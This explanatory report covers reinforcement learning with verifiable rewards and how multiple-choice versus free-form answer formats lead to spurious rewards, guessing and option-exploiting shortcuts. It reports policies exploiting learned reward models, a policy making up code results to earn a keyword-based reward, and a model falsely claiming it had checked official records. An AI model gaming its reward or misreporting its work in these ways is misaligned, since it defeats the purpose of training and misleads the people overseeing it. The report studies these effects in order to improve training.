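# Multiple-choice and free-form answer formats in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

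## How reasoning models are trained on questions with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models on questions that have a known correct answer. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, a program compares that answer with the reference, and the result is the reward that training tries to increase. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, in which simple checking functions replaced a learned reward model (a second network that scores answers). The method is central to reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, raised the score of one of DeepSeek-AI's models from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

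People who build a training set have to choose a format for the questions. A multiple-choice question lists candidate answers and asks for a letter, while a free-form question shows no options and asks for the answer itself, in words, numbers or symbols. The format affects how often a model is rewarded for a question it has not solved, and so what the training reinforces.

### One question through a training step

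A model can be trained on a school chemistry question such as "How many millilitres of 0.10 M sodium hydroxide neutralise 25 mL of 0.20 M hydrochloric acid?" The base is half as concentrated as the acid, so it takes twice the volume, 50 mL. Training needs only the question and the reference answer "50", without a written solution.

The model being trained is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing what to do next, which here means choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word). The policy begins the step by attempting the question several times. Each attempt, including both the reasoning and the final answer, is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the policy picks its tokens with some randomness. One balances the acid against the base correctly, while another inverts the ratio and gets 12.5. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16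 rollouts for each question, with 32 questions per training step.

A verifier, which can be a rule or a model, then decides whether the final answer is correct. Prompts usually ask for the answer in a marked place, such as a box, so that the verifier can find it. If the correct answer is 50, a rollout that ends in 50 gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. Many recipes also check the layout of the response. DeepSeek-AI adds a separate reward for layout, while *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward only if both the answer and the layout are right, and neither recipe scores the reasoning.

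The ones and zeros then have to become a training signal. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this by comparing the rollouts on a question with one another. For each rollout it computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts reach 50. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. These advantages depend only on how the rewards compare within the group. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but the advantages are the same because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale.

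The last step updates the policy's weights. Every token in a rollout has that rollout's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the 4 correct rollouts somewhat more probable and the tokens of the 12 wrong ones somewhat less probable. A rollout that reaches the correct answer by luck gets the same advantage as one that reaches it by sound reasoning.

Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set range in a single update. *DAPO* calculates that at the common setting of 0.2, this limit is 0.012 for a token that starts with a probability of 0.01. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. *DAPO* drops this penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

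*Tulu 3* used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO compares each rollout with the prediction of a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. The gains in *Tulu 3* were much smaller than DeepSeek-AI's. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, where there was little room for improvement.

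### Groups that carry no signal

If all 16 rollouts reach 50, the mean reward is 1, and if all 16 miss, it is 0. Either way, every reward equals the mean, so the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are all 0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does in its statement of the formula. Every advantage is then 0, and the rewards for that question contribute nothing to the update. A drift penalty, if the recipe has one, still affects the policy, but it does not depend on whether the answers were right.

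In the training runs behind *DAPO*, the share of questions that the policy always got right kept growing, so fewer and fewer questions in each batch contributed to training. *DAPO* therefore discarded every question whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full of questions with both right and wrong rollouts. Added to the recipe's other changes, this filter raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that the filter wastes the compute used to generate rollouts for the discarded questions. *DAPO* argues that the longest rollouts account for most of the waiting time anyway, and reports that its runs reached the same performance sooner with the filter.

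If only 1 rollout out of 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87, more than double what each correct rollout gets when 4 are right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantages when almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong, because the spread is then small. A lone correct answer to a very hard question is therefore reinforced unusually strongly, even if the policy reached it by luck.

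The answer format affects whether the policy learns from a question it cannot solve. If the chemistry question requires such a policy to produce a number, all 16 rollouts will most likely receive zero reward, and the policy will not change. If the question offers four volumes to choose from, some rollouts will pick 50 by luck. Rewards then differ within the group and the policy changes, partly because of what researchers call spurious rewards, which are rewards for a correct final answer reached by flawed reasoning.

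### Stems, distractors and the range of answer formats

A multiple-choice version of the same question might offer A) 12.5 mL, B) 25 mL, C) 50 mL and D) 100 mL. The question text without these options is the stem. The wrong options are distractors, and a good one usually matches a plausible mistake. Here, inverting the ratio gives 12.5 mL, and overlooking the concentrations gives 25 mL. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives the stem and the options, writes a chain of reasoning and a selected answer, and gets a reward of 1 if that answer is correct.

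The policy's final answer often has to be just the letter of the chosen option. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) includes its prompts for two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Each prompt contains the problem, the options, and instructions to reason step by step and then give a boxed final answer containing only the letter.

Option letters sit at one end of a range. The table sets out the main formats, with examples built on the neutralisation question.

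| Answer format | Example | How a verifier checks it | Guess rate | What the prompt gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | C | Compares one letter | 25% with four options, 10% with ten, for a blind pick | Every candidate, including the correct one |
| True/false | "50 mL neutralises the acid exactly": true | Compares one word | 50% | One candidate |
| Number | 50 | Compares two values | Low; depends on how many values are plausible | Usually the unit |
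| Expression | acid concentration × acid volume ÷ base concentration | Tests whether two formulas are equivalent | Close to zero for anything elaborate | The quantities involved |
| Short text | "sodium chloride", if the question asks for the salt | Matches strings, or asks a model whether two answers agree | Low, but higher where few names are plausible | The kind of thing wanted |
| Long text | An explanation of why the base takes twice the volume | Needs a model or a person as judge | No meaningful figure | The topic |

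Computer code is a further case, in which the verifier runs the program against a set of tests.

Text answers are harder to check than multiple-choice letters because a rule that compares strings will reject correct answers in unfamiliar wording. Akter and colleagues give the example of a reference answer "(A) Sky is blue" and a response that picks A but adds that the sky is generally blue most times. Exact matching would reject this response even though its meaning is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats such rejections as one of two kinds of noise in the reward; the other is the acceptance of wrong answers.

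When rule-based checks are too brittle, a model can be trained as the verifier instead. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses such a verifier as its baseline. It is a small mathematics model, fine-tuned on data from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether a predicted answer is equivalent to the reference answer, given the question. RLVR can then be used on questions with short text answers, but the reward is only as good as the verifier's judgments. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI chose not to use learned reward models of any kind on reasoning tasks because, in its experience, policies learn to exploit them over a long training run.

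Another way is to rewrite the question so that the answer is easy to check. *DAPO* does this for free-form mathematics problems. If the answer has the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrites the problem to ask for a + b + c. An answer of (3 + √5)/2 becomes 10, which any program can read. However, a small whole number is easier to guess than an expression containing a square root, and the rewritten problem reveals the form of the original answer because it has to define a, b and c.

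The answer format has two side effects that are fixed before training starts. It determines the guess rate, which is the chance of getting the correct final answer without solving the question, and how much information the prompt reveals. A format with a lower guess rate can reveal more. A true/false question has a guess rate of 50% but shows only one candidate answer. A ten-option question lowers the guess rate to 10% for a random pick, but it shows the correct answer along with nine others to compare it with.

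Information in the prompt can also raise the guess rate above that of a blind pick. In the chemistry question, the base is more dilute than the acid, so more than 25 mL must be needed. A model that notices this can reject A and B, and a random choice between C and D is then right half the time. Rejecting options in this way, instead of deriving the answer from the stem, is called elimination. The reasoning about dilution is sound chemistry, but it involves much less than the calculation the question was meant to exercise.

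### Why training sets contain multiple-choice questions at all

Builders of mathematics datasets can largely avoid the problem because competitions and exams supply many free-form questions with short answers that a program can check. The 26,000 mathematics questions in the reinforcement learning data for *DeepSeek-R1* all have a number, an expression or an equation as their answer. DeepSeek-AI left out proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine.

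Unlike the mathematics questions, the same dataset's 22,000 science questions are all multiple-choice, with four to eight options each. Most are on chemistry and biology, with some on physics and a few on medicine. The logic puzzles that DeepSeek-AI collected from the web are also multiple-choice, which it says is meant to make the assessment objective and consistent.

Akter and colleagues, who wanted to extend this kind of training to fields such as law and the social sciences, started from a similar imbalance. All of their roughly 196,000 mathematics questions were free-form, while about three quarters of their 393,000 other questions were multiple-choice. A scarcity of checkable free-form questions explains only part of that share, because about 193,000 of the multiple-choice questions were synthetic and the team chose their format. Another 100,000 of the non-mathematical questions came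 from a free-form collection, so checkable free-form questions on general subjects do exist.

The imbalance comes mostly from the answers. A competent answer to what a doctor should do next for a patient with certain symptoms, or to whether a contract is binding, may take a sentence or a page and can be worded in many ways. Examiners in such subjects have long dealt with this by writing multiple-choice questions, which list the acceptable answer alongside several unacceptable ones. Their exams now provide a ready supply of questions with an unambiguous key. Two medical projects that Guo and colleagues discuss, AlphaMed and Med-RLVR, train directly on these kinds of questions.

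Anyone building a dataset outside mathematics must therefore choose between two kinds of error. The verifier may misgrade free-form answers, while it almost never misgrades multiple-choice ones, but choosing the correct option is weaker evidence that the model solved the question. Builders concerned about this have either discarded multiple-choice questions, converted them into free-form ones, or kept the options and tried to make the wrong ones harder to rule out.

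## How flawed reasoning earns reward by chance

Guo and colleagues separate solved questions from lucky guesses by splitting the probability of reward according to whether the reasoning was valid:

P(reward) = P(valid reasoning) × P(correct option, given valid reasoning) + P(flawed reasoning) × P(correct option, given flawed reasoning)

The product after the plus sign is the probability of a spurious reward.

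Valid reasoning can also end in a wrong option and receive no reward. Guo and colleagues attribute this mostly to formatting errors and failures to follow instructions, and consider a zero reward appropriate. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a test of a small model. Asked for the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself, the model correctly finds 18,107, which is option C, but then boxes B. In training, such a rollout would score 0, and the update would make both the correct factorisation and the wrong letter less likely.

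Whether rewarding a correct letter after flawed reasoning is a verifier error depends on what the reward is for. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that it is not an error if the designer only wants correct answers. If the designer wants valid reasoning, it is a false positive, meaning a reward for a response that should not have earned one. A program that rewards every correct letter and no others can therefore still be wrong much of the time when the goal is valid reasoning.

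### What determines the chance of a lucky choice

Guo and colleagues model the chance of picking the correct option after flawed reasoning as a mixture of two behaviours:

P(correct option, given flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of random guessing in the mixture. If λ is 1, the model always guesses at random and succeeds with probability 1/n. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, goes to s, which is also between 0 and 1 and measures the model's systematic preference for the correct option over the distractors despite its flawed reasoning.

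Weak distractors raise s because a model can rule them out without solving the problem. If the neutralisation question listed a negative volume, even a model that couldn't do the calculation would avoid it. Strong distractors lower s by matching the results of likely mistakes. A rollout that inverts the ratio gets 12.5 mL, picks it under A and earns no reward. If 12.5 mL weren't listed, the same rollout would have to choose among the remaining volumes in some other way, and it might pick 50 mL and earn the reward.

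Adding options reduces only the guessing term in the formula. If λ is 0.5 and s stays at 0.8, going from four options to ten lowers the success rate from 52.5% to 45%, half the drop that would occur with blind guessing. In practice, extra options may also change s, and Guo and colleagues found far fewer spurious rewards with ten options than with two.

The formula is more useful for classifying causes than for measuring them, because different values can give the same success rate. On four-option questions, a model that never guesses and has an s of 0.4 succeeds 40% of the time, and so does a model that guesses 80% of the time and otherwise always prefers the correct option.

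### A worked example under GRPO

Suppose a policy reasons validly in 10% of its rollouts on a question, always reaching the correct answer when it does, and guesses blindly in the other 90%. If the question has four options, then out of 1,000 rollouts, 100 earn reward through valid reasoning and about 225 through lucky guesses, so 69% of the rewarded rollouts are lucky guesses. With ten options, only about 90 guesses are rewarded, and the share falls to 47%. With a free-form answer that can't be guessed, the share is zero.

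In a large GRPO group on the free-form question, the mean reward is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so a valid rollout has an advantage of 3.0. With four options, the mean rises to 0.325 and the standard deviation to 0.468, so valid rollouts and lucky guesses both have an advantage of 1.44.

| | Four options | Ten options | Unguessable free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that earn reward | 32.5% | 19% | 10% |
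| Spurious share of those | 69% | 47% | 0% |
| Advantage of any rewarded rollout | +1.44 | +2.06 | +3.00 |
| Average advantage of flawed rollouts | −0.16 | −0.23 | −0.33 |

The difference is smaller in practice because groups are small. With eight rollouts, no advantage can exceed 2.65, and a valid rollout's advantage averages about 2.10 on the free-form question and 1.31 on the four-option one.

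Wang and colleagues split the success rate in the same way and use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the learning signal that comes from guessing. They write the advantage of a correct rollout as √(number wrong ÷ number correct). With 16 rollouts and four options, blind guessing alone should produce 4 correct answers. A group with only 1 correct answer has done worse than chance, yet its correct rollout gets an unusually large advantage of 3.87.

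Guessing could account for an estimated 53.4% of the correct answers that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, gave on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems, before any further training. The estimated share was 22.8% on SAT-Math, where the model was right more often. Both estimates assume that the model guesses uniformly whenever it does not know the answer.

The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout the same fixed advantage and scales the penalty on wrong ones so that the two balance. Trained this way on mathematics problems, the small model scored 71.88% on SAT-Math, against 65.62% with GRPO, and 35.43% on AQuA, against 29.53%. It did worse than with GRPO on MATH-500, a free-form test, scoring 53.6% against 56.6%. The SAT-Math gain may be fragile, since every reported SAT-Math score is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test has 64 questions and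 the gain is four of them.

SignBalance does not separate guesses from reasoning, however. Dividing both of GRPO's advantages by √(number wrong ÷ number correct) gives the SignBalance values, up to the fixed scale. Lucky guesses therefore get the same share of the reinforcement within a question as they do under GRPO, but questions with few correct rollouts count for less relative to other questions. That may well help if many rare successes are guesses, but it also weakens the signal from hard questions that the policy has just begun to solve.

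### Questions the policy cannot solve

When a multiple-choice question is entirely beyond the policy, the policy can earn reward only by guessing correctly. With four options and a group of eight rollouts, the guesses are all wrong about 10% of the time and almost never all right. The other 90% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, so they produce an update. That share is 57% with ten options and 99% for true/false questions. A free-form version whose answer can't be guessed produces no updates.

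These mixed groups carry no information about how to reason, because none of the rollouts reasoned validly. Correct guesses get positive advantages and wrong ones get negative advantages, which cancel over many groups. A single update can still be large, since about 27% of groups contain exactly one correct guess, whose advantage is 2.65. The *DAPO* filter gives little protection because it keeps partly solved questions as useful, and the unsolvable four-option question looks partly solved nine times out of ten.

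The multiple-choice version of the chemistry question also doesn't help the policy learn the missing calculation, even when a lucky guess of C earns the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as a competition in which ways of answering become more or less probable according to their rewards. In this model, a way of answering that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because training has nothing to amplify.

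The noise can do some harm. The correct letter stays the same each time a question returns, so repeated passes through a dataset can teach the policy to memorise it, which raises the training reward without improving the reasoning. Noise can also affect the policy through the training algorithm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which even random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500, through a bias that GRPO's clipping introduces. And since a response of "I don't know" earns nothing, a blind guess always earns more reward on average.

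### Guessable free-form answers

A model can still guess the right answer when a question lists no options. A question that asks whether a series converges, for example, has only two possible answers. The filters used to build *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025), a large mathematics dataset for reinforcement learning, matched 5,375 yes/no questions and 949 true/false questions. These were rare compared with multiple-choice questions, of which the filters matched 117,018.

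Small whole numbers are a much more common case. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from the training half of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, by the form of their answers. In 24.41% of them, the answer was an integer between −10 and 10, which a random pick from that range matches 4.76% of the time. Adding larger integers up to 100 in absolute value, simple fractions, percentages and answers from a short list raises the share to 55.95%, all with answers that a blind guess would match at least about 0.5% of the time. This broader share fell from 69.2% among the easiest problems to 45.9% among the hardest.

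A program that always gives the most common answer, "2", would score 2.69% on these problems. The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of the problems, so picking one of the ten at random would score about 2%. Wang and colleagues give 20.6% as the score for random picking, which cannot be right because random picking cannot beat always giving the most common answer.

Even a low chance of guessing correctly matters somewhat when the policy makes many attempts. If it blindly guesses integers between −10 and 10 on a problem it cannot solve, and the answer lies in that range, about 32% of groups of eight will contain at least one correct guess. Usually there is only one, and GRPO reinforces a lone correct response most strongly. This is still much lower than the 90% for four options, and the problem practically disappears for answers such as algebraic expressions.

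### Noise and learnable shortcuts

In the worked example, guessing earned more than two thirds of the rewards, but training would still have pushed the policy towards valid reasoning. The last row of the table shows why. A lucky guess has an advantage of +1.44, but three out of four guesses are wrong and have an advantage of −0.69 each, so the average advantage of flawed rollouts is −0.16.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this as a general result. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after valid reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, p the share of valid rollouts and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group the average advantages are:

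- valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

As long as valid reasoning is more likely to earn reward than flawed reasoning (α > β) and both kinds of rollout occur, training makes valid reasoning more common and flawed reasoning less common. Blind guessing among four options easily meets the first condition, since β is 0.25 and α is close to 1.

Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for verifiers that make random errors. The gap in average advantage between good and bad responses is J/σ, where J is the rate at which the verifier accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, learning still goes in the right direction, but more slowly. If blind guesses among four options are treated as bad responses that the verifier accepts a quarter of the time, J is 0.75. In the worked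 example, the gap shrinks from 3.33 to 1.60, so learning at that point is a little under half as fast as with free-form answers. The slowdown eases as the policy improves, because it guesses less often.

Experiments with random errors mostly agree. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and corrupted up to 20% of the rewards. Average performance late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run, although the confidence intervals include larger losses. Gupta and Joshi list cases where errors did more harm, including a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. They also note that in experiments by Rad and colleagues, wrongly accepted answers did more damage than wrongly rejected ones at the same J. Guessing causes only the first kind of error.

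The theorem by Wen and colleagues covers flawed reasoning as a whole, so a particular kind that beats blind guessing can still gain while the average loses. Suppose 10% of rollouts on a four-option question derive the answer, 20% rule out two options and pick between the remaining two, and 70% guess blindly. The group mean reward is then 0.375, and the average advantage is +1.29 for derivation, +0.26 for elimination and −0.26 for blind guessing. These figures are also this report's own calculations. Flawed rollouts together average −0.14, as the theorem requires, but the update still makes elimination more probable.

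A method becomes more likely when its success rate is above the group mean. Elimination that succeeds half the time therefore becomes less likely once the policy gets more than half of its rollouts right. If the policy never learns to derive the answer to a question, the mean can stay below half, and elimination remains the best method available. Elimination that rules out all three distractors always succeeds, so it gets the same advantage as a full derivation throughout training. In the model by Rad and colleagues, when several ways of answering all deserve reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. This suggests that perfect elimination could replace derivation on multiple-choice questions if the policy uses it more often at first, though they did not test that case.

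The clearest experimental evidence that policies learn such shortcuts comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models to add and subtract decimals using verifiers with deliberate errors. Random errors, which depended only on whether the answer was correct, mostly delayed learning. Systematic errors also depended on the question or the response, and one of these, accepting near misses, did more harm. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, and accuracy levelled off below that of a run with an error-free verifier.

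Egashira and colleagues also had the verifier reward any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When it was "python", the policy wrote code it could not run and made up the result. Gupta and Joshi report the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. The damage depended on how common the word was at first and how far above average the responses containing it scored. A word that earned the undeserved reward only half the time did not come to dominate the policy's responses, which fits the rule that a shortcut has to earn more reward than what the policy already does.

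However, not every systematic error grows during training. Zhang trained small code models on 250 programming tasks whose original tests let some wrong programs pass, and compared them with models trained on much more extensive tests. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Yet the share of rewarded wrong programs was no higher after 400 steps than at the start, and on new tasks the two groups of models ended only 0.20 points apart. The wrong programs resembled mistakes the models made before training, and there was no sign that the models had learned to look for gaps in the tests.

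In Zhang's experiment, each gap was specific to one task, so finding it didn't help with the next. Eliminating answer options can work on any question with weak distractors, so training can reinforce it across the whole dataset.

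## How models use the options instead of solving the question

A list of options can help a model answer a question it cannot solve. The model can reject implausible options, substitute each option back into the problem, pick the option nearest to a rough or faulty result, or look for cues in the options.

### Four strategies

A model can reach the correct option by elimination even when its reasons for ruling out the others make no sense. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, describe a model that was asked for a New Zealand actress's date of birth, given her photograph and a list of seven dates. The model names the actress, notes that New Zealand's national holiday falls on 6 February, and rules out 15 June, 15 July and 25 July as too close to the New Year. It then chooses 5 July 1984, the correct answer. None of the rejected dates is near the New Year, and 5 July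 lies between two of them, so the same argument would have ruled it out. A verifier that compares only the option letter would still give this response full reward.

A model can work backwards from the options by substituting them into the question. The equation 2ˣ + x = 11 cannot be solved for x with school algebra, but if the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model can find that 3 works, since 8 + 3 = 11. This check is valid mathematics, and the model skips only the work of finding a candidate. When the answer is a small whole number, a model can do much the same without options by trying numbers in turn. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of frontier models on science benchmarks, lists enumeration and answer-first verification among the ways models get correct answers while bypassing the reasoning that a question is meant to test.

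A model can also do the calculation, get it wrong and choose the nearest option. In the neutralisation question, a model that got 46 mL through an arithmetic slip would still choose 50 mL, because the other options are 12.5, 25 and 100 mL. If the question had no options, the verifier would reject 46 mL.

Models can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested this in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. In one example, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. This was correct, since the hidden question asked which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas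 stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2026), in *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from seeing answer options. They tested 27 models on 15 question-answering benchmarks, with the questions presented in five ways. These differed in whether the model saw options, whether it could reason before or after seeing them, and whether "none of the above" sometimes replaced the right answer. The table groups the main variants.

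| What the model sees | When it reasons | What can earn a correct mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stem only | Before a free-form answer | Solving the question |
| Stem and options together | After seeing the options | Solving it, or any of the four strategies |
| Options only | After seeing the options | Cues in the options, or guessing |
| Stem first, options later | Before seeing the options; it then picks a letter at once | Solving it, matching a result to an option, or guessing |
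| "None of the above" in place of the right option on some questions | Varies | As above, but on those questions the model must reject every other option |

The format gap is a model's accuracy with options minus its accuracy on the same or matched questions without them. For models with more than about 50 billion parameters, the gap was 30 to 40 percentage points when they saw the options before reasoning. Raman and colleagues report even larger gaps for reasoning models, but OpenAI's o3 must be an exception. It answered 77.34% of the questions correctly without options, so its gap could not exceed 22.66 points.

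A model that solves a share p of four-option questions and guesses on the rest should score p + (1 − p)/4. Nearly every model scored higher than this when it saw the options before reasoning, so blind guessing does not explain the gaps between multiple-choice and free-form scores. When models could reason only before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-form performance. Multiple-choice training prompts usually show the options from the start.

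Some of the gain comes from cues that work without the stem, and some from combining the options with the stem. To isolate the second part, Raman and colleagues define exploitation as:

E = (accuracy with stem and options − accuracy with options only) − (accuracy with options last − 1/k)

Here k is the number of options. For the accuracy with options last, a question counts as correct if either the model's free-form answer or the option it picked afterwards was right.

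Suppose a model scores 85% on four-option questions when it sees the question and options together, 35% when it sees only the options, and 60% when it sees the options last. E is then (85 − 35) − (60 − 25), or 15 points. The raw difference between 85% and 60% is 25 points, and the formula subtracts 10 of them as the effect of cues in the options alone.

A positive E is fairly strong evidence because the formula tends to subtract too much. If a model solved half the questions and used only option cues on the rest, with the same 35% success rate, it would score 67.5% when shown the question and options together. It would score 62.5% when shown the options last, if it guessed blindly on the unsolved half. E would be −5 points instead of 0 because the formula subtracts the value of the cues even on questions the model has already solved.

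Raman and colleagues could calculate E only for models that can pick an option without reasoning again. These were the non-reasoning models and the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off. All but one of these models had a positive E, and the Qwen3 models had a higher E than any non-reasoning model.

When models saw only the options, the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest non-reasoning one. Qwen3-32B did best, at 13 points above chance. The options revealed much more about the answer on some benchmarks than on others. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% without seeing the question. Harder distractors only partly reduced the problem. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and harder distractors than MMLU, which has four. After adjustment for the number of options, reasoning models still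 gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models gained from MMLU's. These results don't show whether harder distractors help in training.

Reasoning models differ from other models in many ways, so their advantage may not come from reasoning. Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on three benchmarks, each with step-by-step reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the models saw the whole question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its responses longer but barely improved its options-only accuracy.

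The nearest-answer strategy accounts for a minority of the gains. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them. In about 23% of these cases, the model had picked the option closest to its own wrong free-form answer. Some non-reasoning models relied on this strategy much more, and for Gemma-3-12b the share was 85.71%. Test writers design distractors to match particular mistakes, but the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made.

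### Adding options and removing the right one

The opposite approach is to add options to free-form questions. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to help write five plausible wrong answers for each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They compared the resulting scores with the score a model would get by answering the questions it already knew and guessing at random among the six options on the rest.

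| Model | Without options | With six options | Expected from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 34% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14% | 39% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 68% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 77% | 57.5% |

If Gemini 2.5 Pro kept all its original correct answers, it must have got about 55% of the remaining questions right. That is slightly better than the 50% expected from narrowing six options down to two and guessing between them.

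In one example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was asked for the date of a resolution in the South Dakota legislature. Without options it answered 18 February 2021, and with options it correctly chose 24 February 2022. Both times it claimed to have found the date in official records, which it had not searched. The options also included 24 February 2021, so it had not simply picked the date nearest to its answer without options.

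Partial knowledge could explain such a choice, since a model that cannot recall a date may still recognise it. Cues in the distractors may also give the answer away. The SimpleQA scores do not distinguish between these explanations, so a model that scores above chance may still have known something about the answer.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the right option with "none of the above" on MMLU-Pro and on MMMU, a college-level test with images. One question showed a picture of a forest and offered a shopping mall, a street, a home and "none of the above". Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the first three, then rejected "none of the above" on the grounds that the picture showed a forest, and answered "home". In another example, a model described a painting's matte finish as typical of egg tempera when egg tempera was an option. When "none of the above" replaced that option, the model described the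 same painting as typical of oil paint.

The models' reasoning disagreed with their final choice in 18% of cases with the original options and in 50% after the correct option was replaced. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, so the rate across all questions is probably lower.

A low score on this test does not always mean that the model lacks the knowledge. GPT-4.1 answered 78.7% of a set of MMLU-Pro questions correctly without any options, but only 54.6% when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. So on at least 24% of the questions, it could produce the answer but failed to reject the distractors.

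Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models shown only the options chose "none of the above" 55.82% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Non-reasoning models chose it 30.05% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the question as a trick. Their average lead over non-reasoning models on options-only questions also shrank from 12.63% to 5.29%, which suggests that much of the lead had depended on the right answer being listed.

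Removing the right answer from the options lowered most scores by 2 to 15 points when models worked on the question before seeing the options. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none of the above" in 58% of the cases where that was correct and 6% of the cases where it was not, so it was much more likely to accept a wrong option than to reject a right one.

### Results on newer models

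*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that models scored much higher on 670 atmospheric science calculation problems when they picked from four options than when they had to write a program to compute the answer without seeing any options. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter 94.5% of the time, but its programs came within 20% of the reference value only 61.9% of the time. After a correction for blind guessing, the gap between the two formats was 30.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20.5 for GPT-5.5 and 38.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

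The transcripts show models using the nearest-answer strategy. They often reached the same wrong value in both conditions, then chose the closest option when they were given a list, sometimes after noting that their own result was not on it. Having to write code makes the task harder, but this explains little of the gap for the stronger models, which scored about as well with code as with prose on another problem set.

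Errors in the answer key explain another part of the gap between multiple-choice and computed-answer scores. Ran and colleagues flagged 19 of the benchmark's 67 question templates as defective. Removing them raised the computed-answer scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, because models had often picked the option marked as correct even when the key was faulty. After the correction for guessing, gaps of 12 to 27 points still remained. In training, options can therefore also lead a policy to earn reward for agreeing with a faulty key.

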